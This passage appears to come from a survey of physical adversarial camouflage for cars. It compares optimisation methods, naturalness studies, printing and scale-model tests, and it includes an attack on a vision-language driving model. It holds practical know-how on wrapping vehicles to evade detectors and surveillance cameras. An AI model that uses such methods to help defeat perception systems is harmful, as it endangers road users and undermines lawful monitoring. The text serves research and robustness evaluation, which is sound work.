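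Other groups have changed the search while keeping an ordinary renderer. The gradient-calibration method, which R-PGA's researchers call GCAC, prioritizes the hardest views. In *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) also found that gradients from different angles conflict. Their method, GRAC, reweights those gradients.

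### Mixing renderers and generating surroundings

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, keep CARLA and use it for as much of the picture as possible. Their method, PAV-Camou, pastes in a rendered car through a mask, as FCA does, but the mask covers only the painted parts, so the windows, wheels and street stay as CARLA drew them. It also randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the painted parts. To make the mask, it renders the car with one shade of grey on the painted parts and another on the rest, then separates the two at a value in between. This render uses no lamps or sunlight, because a highlight can make the two greys look alike.

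PAV-Camou shows the detector realistic windows and wheels, but the pattern still has the simple renderer's light, whereas R-PGA models the light on the pattern in detail. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* varies light, material and viewpoint inside the differentiable renderer, which accounts for the car's shape better than editing finished pictures does.

In CARLA, PAV-Camou lowered Faster R-CNN's precision from 87% to 9%. The strongest rival, the full-surface version of CAC, lowered it to 34%, and a random pattern lowered it to 75%. With DETR, the random pattern cut precision from 89% to 44% and PAV-Camou cut it to 3%, so about half of PAV-Camou's effect didn't depend on optimising the pattern. We can't tell from these figures what the second renderer adds, because Liu, Yan and colleagues removed it only in tests on a scale model, where removing it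 made the pattern less effective.

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make the car appear farther away. The program shrinks a picture of the car and its surroundings, and the diffusion model fills in the empty border. For changes in light, the program only raises or lowers the brightness of the whole picture. The diffusion model doesn't produce new shadows, weather or reflections on the car, although Zhang and colleagues say it simulates the changes a pattern meets in the real world. They also acknowledge that PhyCamo can't handle how the texture blurs as the camera's distance changes.

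PhyCamo's other new part is its loss. Inside a detector, an encoder turns the picture into a list of features before later layers draw boxes. PhyCamo tries to make the features of the painted car resemble those of the same road without a car, and differ from those of the unpainted car. The published formula has the opposite effect. It defines

$$L_{emb} = e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(adv,\,ref)/\tau} - e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(adv,\,new)/\tau}$$

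where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity between two sets of features, $adv$ is the painted car, $ref$ is the empty road and $new$ is the unpainted car. Minimising this makes the painted car less like the empty road and more like the unpainted car. The two terms need to change places, unless the weight on this loss is negative.

The digital results suggest that PhyCamo's main strength is transfer to detectors its patterns weren't computed against. When the patterns were computed against Faster R-CNN and tested on the same detector, PhyCamo succeeded in 90% of cases and DAS in 89%. On YOLOv5, which the attack had not used, PhyCamo succeeded in 37% of cases, the next-best method in 19% and DAS in 7%. The researchers credit the more varied pictures, the new loss and the random transformations applied to each picture before it reaches the encoder. They also say they controlled the training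 data when comparing methods. If every method had the same pictures, the loss and the random transformations must explain the difference.

### Better images or harder optimisation?

R-PGA's digital test is the best evidence on this question because it compares methods of both kinds and removes R-PGA's own components one at a time. The test uses patterns computed against YOLOv3 and runs six detectors on 4,320 CARLA images per pattern. The unpainted car scores only 0.61 because the images include views from directly above, where these detectors do poorly.

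| Pattern | Average AP50 |
|---|---|
| Unpainted car | 0.613 |
| RAUCA | 0.226 |
| GRAC | 0.216 |
| GCAC | 0.179 |
| PGA | 0.157 |
| RAUCA's successor | 0.133 |
| R-PGA without relighting | 0.126 |
| R-PGA without background translation | 0.107 |
| R-PGA without the search for hard conditions | 0.097 |
| R-PGA | 0.068 |

Gaussian splatting alone doesn't explain the gain. PGA uses it and did slightly worse than RAUCA's successor, which uses a mesh and ordinary CARLA pictures. PGA was much stronger against YOLOv3 itself (0.03 compared with 0.11) but transferred less well.

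PGA's own tests had shown a wider lead, mostly when the pattern covered only part of the car. At 10 metres, its average AP50 with partial coverage was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for RAUCA. With full coverage, the figures were 0.06 and 0.10. The lowest camera angle in those tests was 20 degrees above horizontal, and PGA was weakest at that angle. AP50 for Faster R-CNN was 0.21 there, compared with 0.05 at 30 degrees.

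Relighting and background translation each contribute more to R-PGA's attack than its search for hard conditions does. Removing relighting raised the detector's AP50 by 0.058, compared with 0.040 for background translation and 0.029 for the search. Even without the search, R-PGA beat every other method in the table.

Realism may not explain the gain, though. Relighting makes each picture more accurate, but it also adds many kinds of light, which makes the optimisation harder. The two effects were closely connected in the RAUCA experiments, where varied weather strengthened the pattern only when the renderer could show its effect on the car. Removing the relighting may also have brought back colours that change with the camera angle, and that alone would weaken the pattern. An experiment with accurate light from a single environment map would separate accuracy from variety.

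These digital tests also share a weakness with the earlier ones, because the training and test pictures come from the same simulator. PGA and R-PGA reconstruct the car from CARLA images to allow a fair comparison with older methods, so a better reconstruction is only a closer copy of the game engine's output. The results can't show that photographs of a real car make better training material than CARLA does.

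A direct test would be to compute two patterns for the same car with the same search, one from photographs and one from engine images, and try both on the car. Lou and colleagues reconstructed a full-size Volkswagen Golf from 282 frames of drone video, but they didn't test another method's pattern on it. On a 1:24 model car, the AP50 for YOLOv3 with ACTIVE, which was computed from engine images, was within 0.05 of the AP50 with R-PGA, compared with a gap of 0.17 in CARLA.

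Newer detectors also limit how well either improvement works. *R-PGA* includes tests on DINO and GLIP, two larger models that the attack did not use. In CARLA, the pattern lowered AP50 from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. Both models still detected the painted car better than YOLOv3 detected the unpainted one.

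## Making patterns inconspicuous and transferable

Even if a driver wraps a car to avoid cameras and the wrap fools YOLOv3, people can see it and may report it, and the driver rarely knows which detector a camera uses. Some researchers have therefore tried to make their patterns look more ordinary. Others have tried to make one pattern work on detectors and vehicles other than the ones they used to compute it.

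### Patterns that pass for decoration

DAS, the partial-coverage pattern from the earlier comparisons, was an attempt at both. The letters stand for dual attention suppression, because Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, wanted to draw the attention of both the network and any human onlooker away from the car. A network's "attention" here is a heat map of how much each part of the picture contributed to the "car" score. Four networks gave similar heat maps for a picture of a panda, so the researchers reasoned that a pattern that disrupts one network's map should disrupt the others' too. The attack minimises

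$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of separate hot areas, $G_k$ is the total heat in the $k$-th area, $N_k$ is its number of pixels and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole map. The loss falls as the hot areas cool or shrink.

For human onlookers, the program starts from an ordinary picture, such as a smiley-face sticker, and penalises changes to it:

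$$L_e = \big\lVert(\beta E + 1)\odot(T - T_0)\big\rVert_2^2$$

$T_0$ is the texture with the original sticker, $T$ is the current texture, and $E$ is 1 on the sticker's outlines and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta = 8$, the penalty for a change on an outline is 81 times the penalty for the same change elsewhere, so the face keeps its shape.

This constraint weakened the attack only slightly. Averaged over four image classifiers, accuracy was 65% for the plain car, 36% with the attention loss alone and 39% with both losses. For one classifier, ResNet-152, part of the drop came from the sticker itself. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 48% with only the second loss, which leaves the sticker almost unchanged, and to 32% with the full attack. The same sticker made two of the other classifiers more accurate.

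*CNCA* uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to draw the car's texture map from a text prompt such as "yellow black graffiti". The generator converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The attack appends a second list, $F$, and adjusts only that, using a gradient that runs from the detector back through the renderer and the generator. After each step, the program clips every number in $F$:

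$$F \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(F - \eta\nabla L,\; -\tau,\; \tau\big)$$

Here $L$ is the attack loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The published formula adds the gradient, which would help the detector. A small $\tau$ keeps the picture close to what the prompt alone would produce. The researchers also rearranged the texture map to keep connected parts of the body together, so panel edges break up the drawing less.

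The graffiti pattern was computed with five limits, and people scored the images on how natural they looked and how well they fitted the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Limit $\tau$ | AP50, YOLOv3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.52 | 1.71 |

YOLOv3 scored 0.71 on the plain car and 0.64 on a random texture, so the most natural version was barely stronger than random paint. Loosening the limit to 0.5 made the attack much stronger but somewhat less natural. Loosening it further made the images look worse without strengthening the attack. The prompt also affected the results, with an AP50 of 0.48 for yellow and black graffiti and 0.56 for zebra stripes.

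*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from March 2026, describes two ways to make a vehicle match the scene. One copies the look of the area right around the vehicle, so a car would need repainting every time it moved. The other copies something common in that kind of scene, such as trees for a car in a car park or water for a boat on a lake. The researchers train an image generator in two stages. It first learns to restyle vehicles while preserving their pattern of light and dark, which keeps the shape recognisable. The second stage adds a loss that trains the generator to make a detector classify the vehicle as background, and another that keeps the colours close to those from the first stage.

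Restyling with the attack loss lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO photographs from 86% to between 15% and 17%. Restyling without the attack loss lowered it to between 65% and 67%, so the change of style accounts for more than a quarter of the drop. The researchers didn't report AP50 for an attack without the style constraint, so we don't know how much the constraint weakens the attack.

These drops are much larger than most drops for car wraps, but the task is easier because the program edits each photograph separately. The colours don't have to match from one view to the next, as they do on a wrap. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

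### How people judged the patterns

Wang, Liu and colleagues asked 106 people to rate how natural four patterns looked on a scale from 1 to 10. They report the result as 60% for DAS and 40% to 43% for the other three. They did not include an unpainted car for comparison.

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), including three of the DAS researchers, showed CARLA images to 126 participants for 2.5 seconds each while tracking their gaze. Participants then rated how natural each image looked from 1 to 5. The plain car averaged 3.93, and MeshAdv, the most natural-looking of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. In the DAS study, MeshAdv had scored 17 points below DAS, so the two studies ranked these attacks in opposite order. The eye-tracking data also showed nothing distinctive about how people looked at DAS,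 which was designed to escape attention.

Changes in light, angle and distance improved naturalness ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from farther away. The rankings of some attacks also changed with the view. People rated UPC, the pattern from the 2019 Volvo test, above a rival called AdvCam overall but below it at 10 metres. A study that shows each pattern from only one favourable view can therefore get the ranking wrong. Li and colleagues found 20 papers that called their physical attacks natural or stealthy, but 11 of them included no experiment to support the claim.

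For *CNCA*, 45 people rated cars on the same 1-to-5 scale. CNCA's pattern scored 2.84, compared with 2.11 for FCA, 2.05 for DAS and 4.68 for the ordinary car. CNCA's score was higher than those of the other two patterns, but still much closer to them than to the ordinary car's.

The image-editing study asked people which of three edited vehicles best matched a reference area. When the methods copied the surroundings, 53% of answers favoured the new method and 37% the runner-up. When they copied an object from the scene, the figures were 85% and 12%. However, a car that closely matches a tree can still be conspicuous on a motorway. A second survey asked which vehicle looked most natural, and the new method got 71% of the choices for aerial images and 95% for COCO photographs, but the alternatives were weakened versions of the same method.

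None of these studies tested whether people notice the car when they aren't looking for anything odd. Participants who know they are judging paintwork probably look harder than a pedestrian would. A better test would show people ordinary street scenes, give them an unrelated task, and ask afterwards whether anything seemed strange.

Automatic scoring can't yet replace human judges of naturalness. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict people's ratings, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings was 0.75 on simulated images but only 0.43 on real photographs.

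### One pattern for many vehicles

A texture map fits one car model, so an attacker has to refit or recompute the pattern for every new vehicle. *ACTIVE* avoids this with triplanar mapping, which projects the same repeated square onto the car from the side, the front and above. Each part of the surface takes its colour according to the direction it faces, so a door gets the side projection and the roof gets the one from above. *ACTIVE* optimises a single square of 64 by 64 pixels on five CARLA cars at once. The loss targets the detector's most confident box on the car, whatever class the detector assigns to it.

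ACTIVE also has two terms meant to make the pattern look more natural: one favours smooth colour, and the other pulls the colours towards the most common ones in the background. Smoothness alone slightly strengthened the attack, lowering AP50 for YOLOv3 from 22% to 20%, but the two terms together weakened it, raising AP50 to 28%. They also seem to have done little to make the pattern look natural, since participants in the CNCA survey gave ACTIVE 1.84, the lowest score of any pattern.

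The researchers then tested the square on five other cars, in new scenes and with detectors from three families. One-stage detectors, such as YOLOv3, predict boxes directly. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. The third family uses transformers, networks that compare distant parts of an image. The table gives AP50. Its last two columns come from CNCA's separate test on an Audi. Both groups computed their patterns against YOLOv3.

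| Detector | Family | Plain | Random | ACTIVE | ACTIVE in CNCA's test | CNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| YOLOv7 | One-stage | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Dynamic R-CNN | Two-stage | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Two-stage | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
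| PVT | Transformer | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.52 | – | – |

A detector's family is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. In ACTIVE's test, the most and least affected detectors were both transformers, and YOLOv7 was much less affected than the older YOLOv3. Deformable DETR's score fell to 0.15, but random paint alone produced about half of that drop, so the score overstates how well the pattern transfers. On YOLOv7, random paint produced only about a seventh of the drop.

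ACTIVE's pattern also worked better than the older ones on trucks and buses. It affected segmentation models too, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One such model correctly labelled 91% of the car's pixels when the car was plain, 78% when it had random paint and 17% when it had ACTIVE's pattern.

### Attacking several detectors at once

ACTIVE aims for transfer across cars but learns from a single detector. Liu and colleagues, in their May 2026 method, compute one pattern against four. They choose the four by comparing gradients. For detectors $a$ and $b$ with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, the similarity is

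$$S(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means both detectors require the same change to the picture, and −1 means they require opposite changes. The program starts with the least similar pair in a pool of candidates, then repeatedly adds the detector that is least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. It selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

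The loss suppresses every bounding box on the car, as ACTIVE's does in effect. It also reduces the detectors' average internal activation in the area of the car and flattens the peaks, on the theory that different networks build similar internal features even when their final layers differ.

Detectors chosen for being different will often disagree about how to change the paint. To combine their demands, the program divides the texture map into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For each square, it puts the detectors' gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$ and computes

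$$G^{T}G = V\Sigma V^{T} \qquad\qquad G' = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\; G\,V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^{T}$$

$V$ and $\Sigma$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $G^{T}G$, and $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue. The columns of $G'$ are perpendicular and equally long, so they can't cancel when the program adds them up. The sum gives more weight to detectors that are still hard to fool.

In an invented example with two adjustable numbers, the first detector's gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the second's is $(-0.4, 0.3)$, a quarter as long and mostly in the opposite direction. A small descent step using the plain average of the two gradients lowers the first detector's loss by 1.60 times the step size but raises the second's by 0.28 times the step size. After the realignment, with equal weights and the same step size, both losses fall, by 1.19 and 0.02 times the step size, because the large gradient no longer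 outweighs the small one. If the two gradients were equally long, the realigned average would point the same way as the plain one, and only the step length would differ.

In CARLA, the finished pattern brought the detector's confidence below 50% in 77% of cases for the four detectors under attack. Among other detectors, it succeeded in 82% of cases against convolutional networks, the older type that includes YOLOv3, and 80% against transformers. Without the loss on internal features, the latter two figures fell to 69% and 65%. Variety among the detectors mattered more than their number. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, worked poorly as a pair, and adding a fifth detector to the four helped very little.

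Surprisingly, the pattern worked better on detectors it wasn't computed against. One likely reason is that the selection favours unusual detectors, which may also be harder to fool. The "unseen" detectors also came from the same pool, so the researchers had already computed their gradients when choosing the four. Those gradients helped decide which detectors shaped the paint, though they never changed it directly. An attacker facing a sealed camera system wouldn't have access to its gradients.

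### Vision-language driving models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, for example by describing the traffic or recommending a manoeuvre. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed a full-car pattern against one such model, Dolphins. An attack on a detector lowers a score, but Dolphins outputs a sentence that depends on the question. The researchers therefore attacked earlier stages of the model, targeting the encoder, which turns the image into features, and the projector, which converts those features into a form the language model can use. Their loss makes the painted car's features as different as possible from the plain car's, so the pattern doesn't depend on any particular question.

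They tested the attack only in CARLA, where it succeeded in 78% of planning cases, 56% of prediction cases and 28% of perception cases, for an average of 54%. RAUCA, the best of the older patterns, averaged 24%, and a random texture never succeeded.

Another of their measures shows how easily such results can mislead. It scores the overlap in wording between the model's answers for the plain car and for the painted one, with 1 meaning identical answers. The new pattern lowered the score to 0.41, but random paint alone lowered it to 0.60, so most of the change in wording did not come from optimisation. GPT-4's grades for the answers separated the two much better, with random paint scoring 8.2 out of 10 and the new pattern 4.3.

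The camera angles are a bigger worry because the test left out the near-level view of a dashboard camera. The virtual cameras looked down at the car from 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees, and the attack was weakest at 22.5, the angle closest to level. Kong and colleagues also write that the attack still works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals, so their results are not yet evidence of a threat to a driving model the attacker can't inspect.

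### Why transfer in simulation is weak evidence

When a pattern made against YOLOv3 also fools Faster R-CNN in CARLA, only the detector has changed, and the new detector is often similar to the old one. All six detectors in CNCA's simulated test were trained on COCO and came from the same software library. A company may have trained its detector on millions of road images from its own cameras, and those images may include wrapped and painted vehicles. Even within CARLA, Deformable DETR's AP50 for ACTIVE's pattern was nearly three times as high in CNCA's test as in ACTIVE's own.

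An attack on a deployed system has to work with a different detector and on a real car at the same time, and the losses in effectiveness can add up. Suppose a wrap lowers the original detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 in simulation. The confidence is 0.4 with a different detector in simulation, and also 0.4 with the original detector and the wrap printed on a real car. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the wrap passes both tests. But if the two increases of 0.2 add, the confidence with a different detector and a real car is 0.6, and the system detects the car. Testing transfer and printing separately can't rule this out.

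Researchers can also repeatedly test a pattern on their "unseen" detectors and adjust the loss, the prompt or the clipping limit, whereas a driver with a finished wrap gets one attempt and no feedback. In a stricter test, the designers would fix the pattern first, and someone else would then run it on detectors that the designers had never used and that were trained on different data.

The results from commercial traffic-sign systems and the full-size Peugeot are also discouraging for attackers. Failure in simulation is more informative than success, because if a pattern can't fool a second public detector under the same rendered light, there is little reason to expect it to fool an unknown one on the road.

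## Printing the pattern and testing scale models

A finished pattern is an image file that someone has to fit to a particular car, enlarge, print and stick on. Each step can change the optimised colours and shapes. Di and colleagues describe this process for their Peugeot 307. They started from a texture that had worked on a 1:24 model of a different vehicle.

### Fitting the pattern to another car

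Di and colleagues first matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars. They then moved each region of the pattern to its new place on the texture map:

$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

Here $u_s$ is a point's position on the first car's map and $u_t$ is its position on the Peugeot's. $S$ scales the region's width and height by separate factors, $D$ turns or mirrors it, and $t$ shifts it. A further step rotates each region and scales its width and height by the same factor, which keeps the shapes inside it in proportion.

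Suppose a pattern made for a door of 100 by 60 centimetres has to cover one of 110 by 75. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.25 fills the height but makes it 125 centimetres wide, so 15 centimetres of the width must be cropped. Stretching the width by 1.1 and the height by 1.25 keeps the whole pattern but turns circles into ovals. Either way, the pattern on the car differs from the one that was optimised.

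The resized regions no longer match where they meet. Di and colleagues hide the seams with Poisson image fusion, which solves

$$\nabla^2 I = \nabla \cdot v$$

inside each region, with the colours along its edge held fixed. $I$ is the new image and $v$ holds the differences between neighbouring points in the old one. The method preserves these differences as far as it can and lets the overall colour drift until it meets the edge. If the brightness has to rise by 0.2 all the way round a door, every point on the door rises by 0.2. A seam repair can therefore recolour a whole panel.

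A pattern designed for one vehicle may still work on another. Liu and colleagues took a texture computed for an SUV and applied it to a sports car and a minibus in simulation, changing only the texture map. They published pictures in which detectors still fail on both vehicles, but gave no success rate for either.

### Enlarging it

The Peugeot design had to be enlarged to about 24 times its original width and height. Di and colleagues used ordinary interpolation, then sharpened the result with SwinIR, a neural network that adds plausible detail to enlarged pictures. That detail suits a photograph, but it was not optimised to fool a detector. Di and colleagues list lost clarity and geometric distortion from the enlargement among the likely reasons for their weak result on the road.

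How much this matters depends on how much detail the camera can record. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, who designed roof decals to fool drone cameras, calculate the number of pattern points that fall within one camera pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

$R$ is the number of points across the pattern, $s$ is its width in metres, and $g$ is the width of surface that one pixel covers. The decal has 256 points across 2 metres, and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so each pixel spans about seven points. The optimisation blurs the pattern to match, so that the attack doesn't rely on detail the camera would lose.

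The same formula works for a car. Suppose a texture map 512 points wide, the size Liu and colleagues use, covers 5 metres of bodywork. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, $\rho$ is about 1.1 at 10 metres and 5.3 at 50 metres. At 10 metres or more, the camera can't record finer detail than the original 512-point texture already had, so the detail SwinIR adds matters mainly at close range, unless SwinIR also alters the larger shapes.

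### Colours the printer can't make

The usual measure of this problem is the non-printability score. In the form that Di and colleagues use, it is

$$NPS = \sum_{p \in T}\; \min_{c \in C}\; \lVert p - c \rVert$$

where $T$ is the texture, $p$ is the colour of one of its pixels, and $C$ is the set of colours the printer can make. Each pixel adds its distance to the nearest printable colour. On a scale where red, green and blue run from 0 to 1, a pure green of (0, 1, 0) whose nearest printable match is (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) adds 0.47. A printable colour adds nothing.

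Because the score is a sum over pixels, it grows with the number of pixels in the texture. Enlarging a texture four times in each direction multiplies its score by about 16, even though the colours don't change. Dividing each score by the number of pixels makes textures of different sizes comparable.

The score also depends on $C$, and Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers usually use a generic list of colours for it instead of measuring what their own printer produces. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the original. The median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of colour difference on which 1 is barely visible. The colours' average chroma, their distance from grey, fell by 46%.

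A duller palette doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues computed roof decals with the printer's measured colours and with an evenly spaced set of screen colours, using three random starts for each and keeping all other settings the same. In simulation, the printable decals did better against three of six segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors. Neither kind beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. In a further test, the palettes were matched for number of colours, lightness and chroma, and differed only in hue. Their success rates were 3.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than an ordinary decal's.

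The program therefore needs a list of printable colours while it computes the pattern. Di and colleagues calculated their score after fitting and enlarging the texture, as a last check before printing. They say a designer can then adjust the colours if necessary, but doing so may undo part of the optimisation.

### Gloss and matte film

Glossy film reflects the sky and sun, adding brightness to the printed colours. Suppose a pattern's dark areas have a brightness of 0.2 and its light areas 0.6, and a reflection adds 0.5 to both. The dark areas rise to 0.7 and the light areas reach the camera's maximum of 1, so the light areas appear 1.4 times as bright as the dark ones instead of three times.

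Di and colleagues chose a matte PVC film for this reason, and Liu and colleagues used an aluminised matte PET film on their scale model. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* used coated paper for flat patches on the roofs of real vehicles. Neither Di's team nor Liu's printed the same pattern on both glossy and matte film, so their results can't show how much the matte surface helps. A matte surface also spreads reflections out rather than removing them. In the R-PGA scale-model test, five of the six printed patterns worked less well in strong light than in normal light.

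### Results on scale models

The table compares how four patterns performed on scale models and in CARLA. For AP50, the first figure is for the unpainted car and the second is for the patterned one. The three figures for the 1:18 model are success rates against, in order, the four detectors used to compute the pattern, other convolutional networks, and transformers.

| Pattern | Scale model | Photographs per pattern | Detectors | Result on the model | Result in CARLA |
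|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUCA's successor | 1:12 Audi E-Tron | 576 | Six | AP50 0.92 → 0.45 | AP50 0.73 → 0.08 |
| R-PGA | 1:24 Audi Q5 | About 1,200 | YOLOv3 | AP50 0.91 → 0.28 | AP50 0.53 → 0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 factory model | Not given | Three groups | 65.71%, 72.76%, 70.63% | 76.81%, 82.08%, 79.99% |
| Gradient calibration | 1:24 Audi E-Tron | Not given | Not given | Graph only | AP50 0.90 → 0.02 (YOLOv3) |

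All four teams found a real effect on a physical object, and the three that reported figures measured a smaller effect than in CARLA. Printing alone doesn't explain the drop, because the camera angles, backgrounds and light also changed.

The RAUCA team photographed its models with a phone from four heights, in sunlight, shade and darkness. The new pattern's lead over the older ACTIVE pattern shrank from 0.15 in CARLA to 0.05 on the models. Oddly, the paper lists eight directions at 15-degree steps, which would cover less than a third of the circle around the car. It also gives the camera distances as 5 and 10 centimetres, which are probably misprints, because a 1:12 E-Tron is about 40 centimetres long and wouldn't fit in a phone picture taken from that close.

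The R-PGA team moved the camera all the way round its model at 20 to 50 centimetres, but only at 30 or 60 degrees above level, so it did not test the low angles at which earlier patterns did worst in simulation. The ranking of the patterns also changed between simulation and the model. Against YOLOv3 in CARLA, ACTIVE was the fifth strongest of the six printed patterns, but on the model it came second, with an AP50 of 0.33, just ahead of RAUCA's successor at 0.35. One possible reason is that several of the rival textures were designed for an Audi E-Tron and would have needed refitting to the Q5, whereas ACTIVE is a repeating square computed on five different cars.

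*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* provides only limited evidence for its gradient-calibration pattern. It describes tests at three camera heights and three distances, and reports that real conditions were harder than simulation and that low angles were hardest. The detector's AP50 fell as the camera moved away, whereas in CARLA it had risen slightly, from 0.01 at 5 metres to 0.04 at 15. The researchers think the detector works less well at longer range and the uncovered tyres become harder to make out. If they are right, an unpainted model would also become harder to detect, so the pattern explains only part of the fall. The R-PGA team printed the same pattern and got a less favourable result, an average AP50 of 0.56 on the Q5 model, compared with 0.12 in the team's CARLA test.

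Liu and colleagues' success rate was only 9 to 11 percentage points lower on their scale model than in CARLA. They attribute most of the drop to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where they took the photographs. That is plausible, but the ink, the film and the model also differed from the simulation, and they didn't test these separately. They propose recreating the real setting in their renderer, which would help to show how much of the drop the scenes caused. They count a photograph as a success if the detector's confidence is below 50%, but for the unpainted model they give only example scores and no overall rate. Some of the reported successes may therefore not be due to the pattern.

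Shrestha and colleagues got no successes at all in 21 trials with printed decals on die-cast vehicles. Their comparison was unusually clean, because they photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from one camera position, in the same light. But 21 trials are few. For zero successes in $n$ trials, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

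which is 13.3% for $n = 21$. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test can't rule out that the decal worked just as well in print. Three more failures would have brought the limit below the simulated rate.

### Projecting the pattern instead of printing it

The researchers who camouflage vehicles by image editing tested their method with a projector. They 3D-printed 18-centimetre cars in matte plastic for the aerial scenes, and small models of whole street or lake scenes for the COCO photographs. In a nearly dark room they projected the original picture onto the plastic and photographed it with a phone. They then edited that photograph to add the camouflage, projected the result and took a second photograph.

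In the first photograph, which serves as a control, Faster R-CNN's confidence in the vehicle was almost the same as for the original digital image, so the plastic and the projector had little effect by themselves. With the camouflage, the researchers report a 100% success rate on only 15 test images, nine aerial and six from COCO. That result depends on high confidence thresholds of 0.948 and 0.806, which they chose because these worked best on ordinary images. Some camouflaged vehicles may have scored as high as 0.55 in the aerial scenes and 0.71 in the others, so the detector might have found them at the common threshold of 0.5.

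Projection also avoids most of the difficulties of a wrap. It involves no ink, film or seams, and the room has almost no other light. The camera sits close to the projector, so the pattern only has to work from the one viewpoint the program made it for. The test shows that the edited colours survive a projector and a phone camera, but surviving on a car is much harder.

### What a toy car can stand in for

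A photograph doesn't record absolute size. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ covers

$$L_{px} = \frac{f\,L}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Dividing both the length and the distance by 24 leaves the result unchanged, so a 1:24 model at 50 centimetres fills as many pixels as the real car at 12 metres. The R-PGA photographs therefore stand in for distances of about 5 to 12 metres. To imitate 50 metres, the team would have had to move the camera back to about 2 metres.

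The camera's height has to be scaled down too. A dashboard camera 1.3 metres above the road corresponds to a lens about 5 centimetres above the table, far lower than most people would hold a phone.

The equation also works in reverse. Shrestha and colleagues had planned to work out the camera's position from a frame of printed markers, but they put the frame together wrongly, so they calculated the distance from the vehicle's known length and the focal length stored in the image file. Other testers can do the same if the camera is roughly square-on to the vehicle, so that the vehicle's length isn't foreshortened.

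Depth of field, the range of distances in sharp focus, doesn't scale in the same way. At close range it shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a camera from 50 centimetres to 25 makes the sharp zone about a quarter as deep. The nose of a model can then be sharp while its tail is blurred, which rarely happens with a real car 12 metres away. Blur weakens the pattern at that end of the car but also makes the car harder to recognise, so the pattern can seem either less or more effective than it is.

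Highlights from the sun fall in about the same places on an accurate model as on the real car, but the other reflections come from a table and a room instead of a road and buildings. A sticker 1 millimetre out of place on a 1:24 model is equivalent to one 2.4 centimetres out of place on the real car. Toy windows are often dark plastic with little behind them. Uncovered windows and wheels help a detector recognise a real car, so a toy with crude ones may be easier to hide from it.

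The tester should therefore run the detector on the unpainted model first. An AP50 above 0.9, as in the RAUCA and R-PGA tests, is reassuring, but the tester should also check the confidence scores. If they are barely above the detection threshold, a small drop is enough to make the detector miss the model.

Even a convincing result on a toy car leaves part of the fabrication process untested. The pattern doesn't have to be printed several metres wide, one sheet can cover several panels, and the pattern needs no refitting if the toy is a model of the car used in the simulator.

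## Testing full-size vehicles

Few people have wrapped a full-size car and measured the effect. Di and colleagues did so with their Peugeot 307 saloon. In August 2026 a privacy project ran a less formal test by driving a wrapped Toyota past a working surveillance camera.

### The Peugeot in daylight

Di and colleagues parked the Peugeot facing north, south, east and west in turn, which changed the side lit by the sun. Each time, they walked round it taking photographs at two distances, described only as close and far, and took more from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 daytime photographs include both the plain and the wrapped car.

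They ran six public detectors, all trained on COCO, on the photographs without retraining. YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 are successive members of one family. SSD is an older one-stage detector, Faster R-CNN has two stages, and RT-DETR is a fast detector built on a transformer. The figures are percentages.

| Detector | AP50, plain | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, wrapped |
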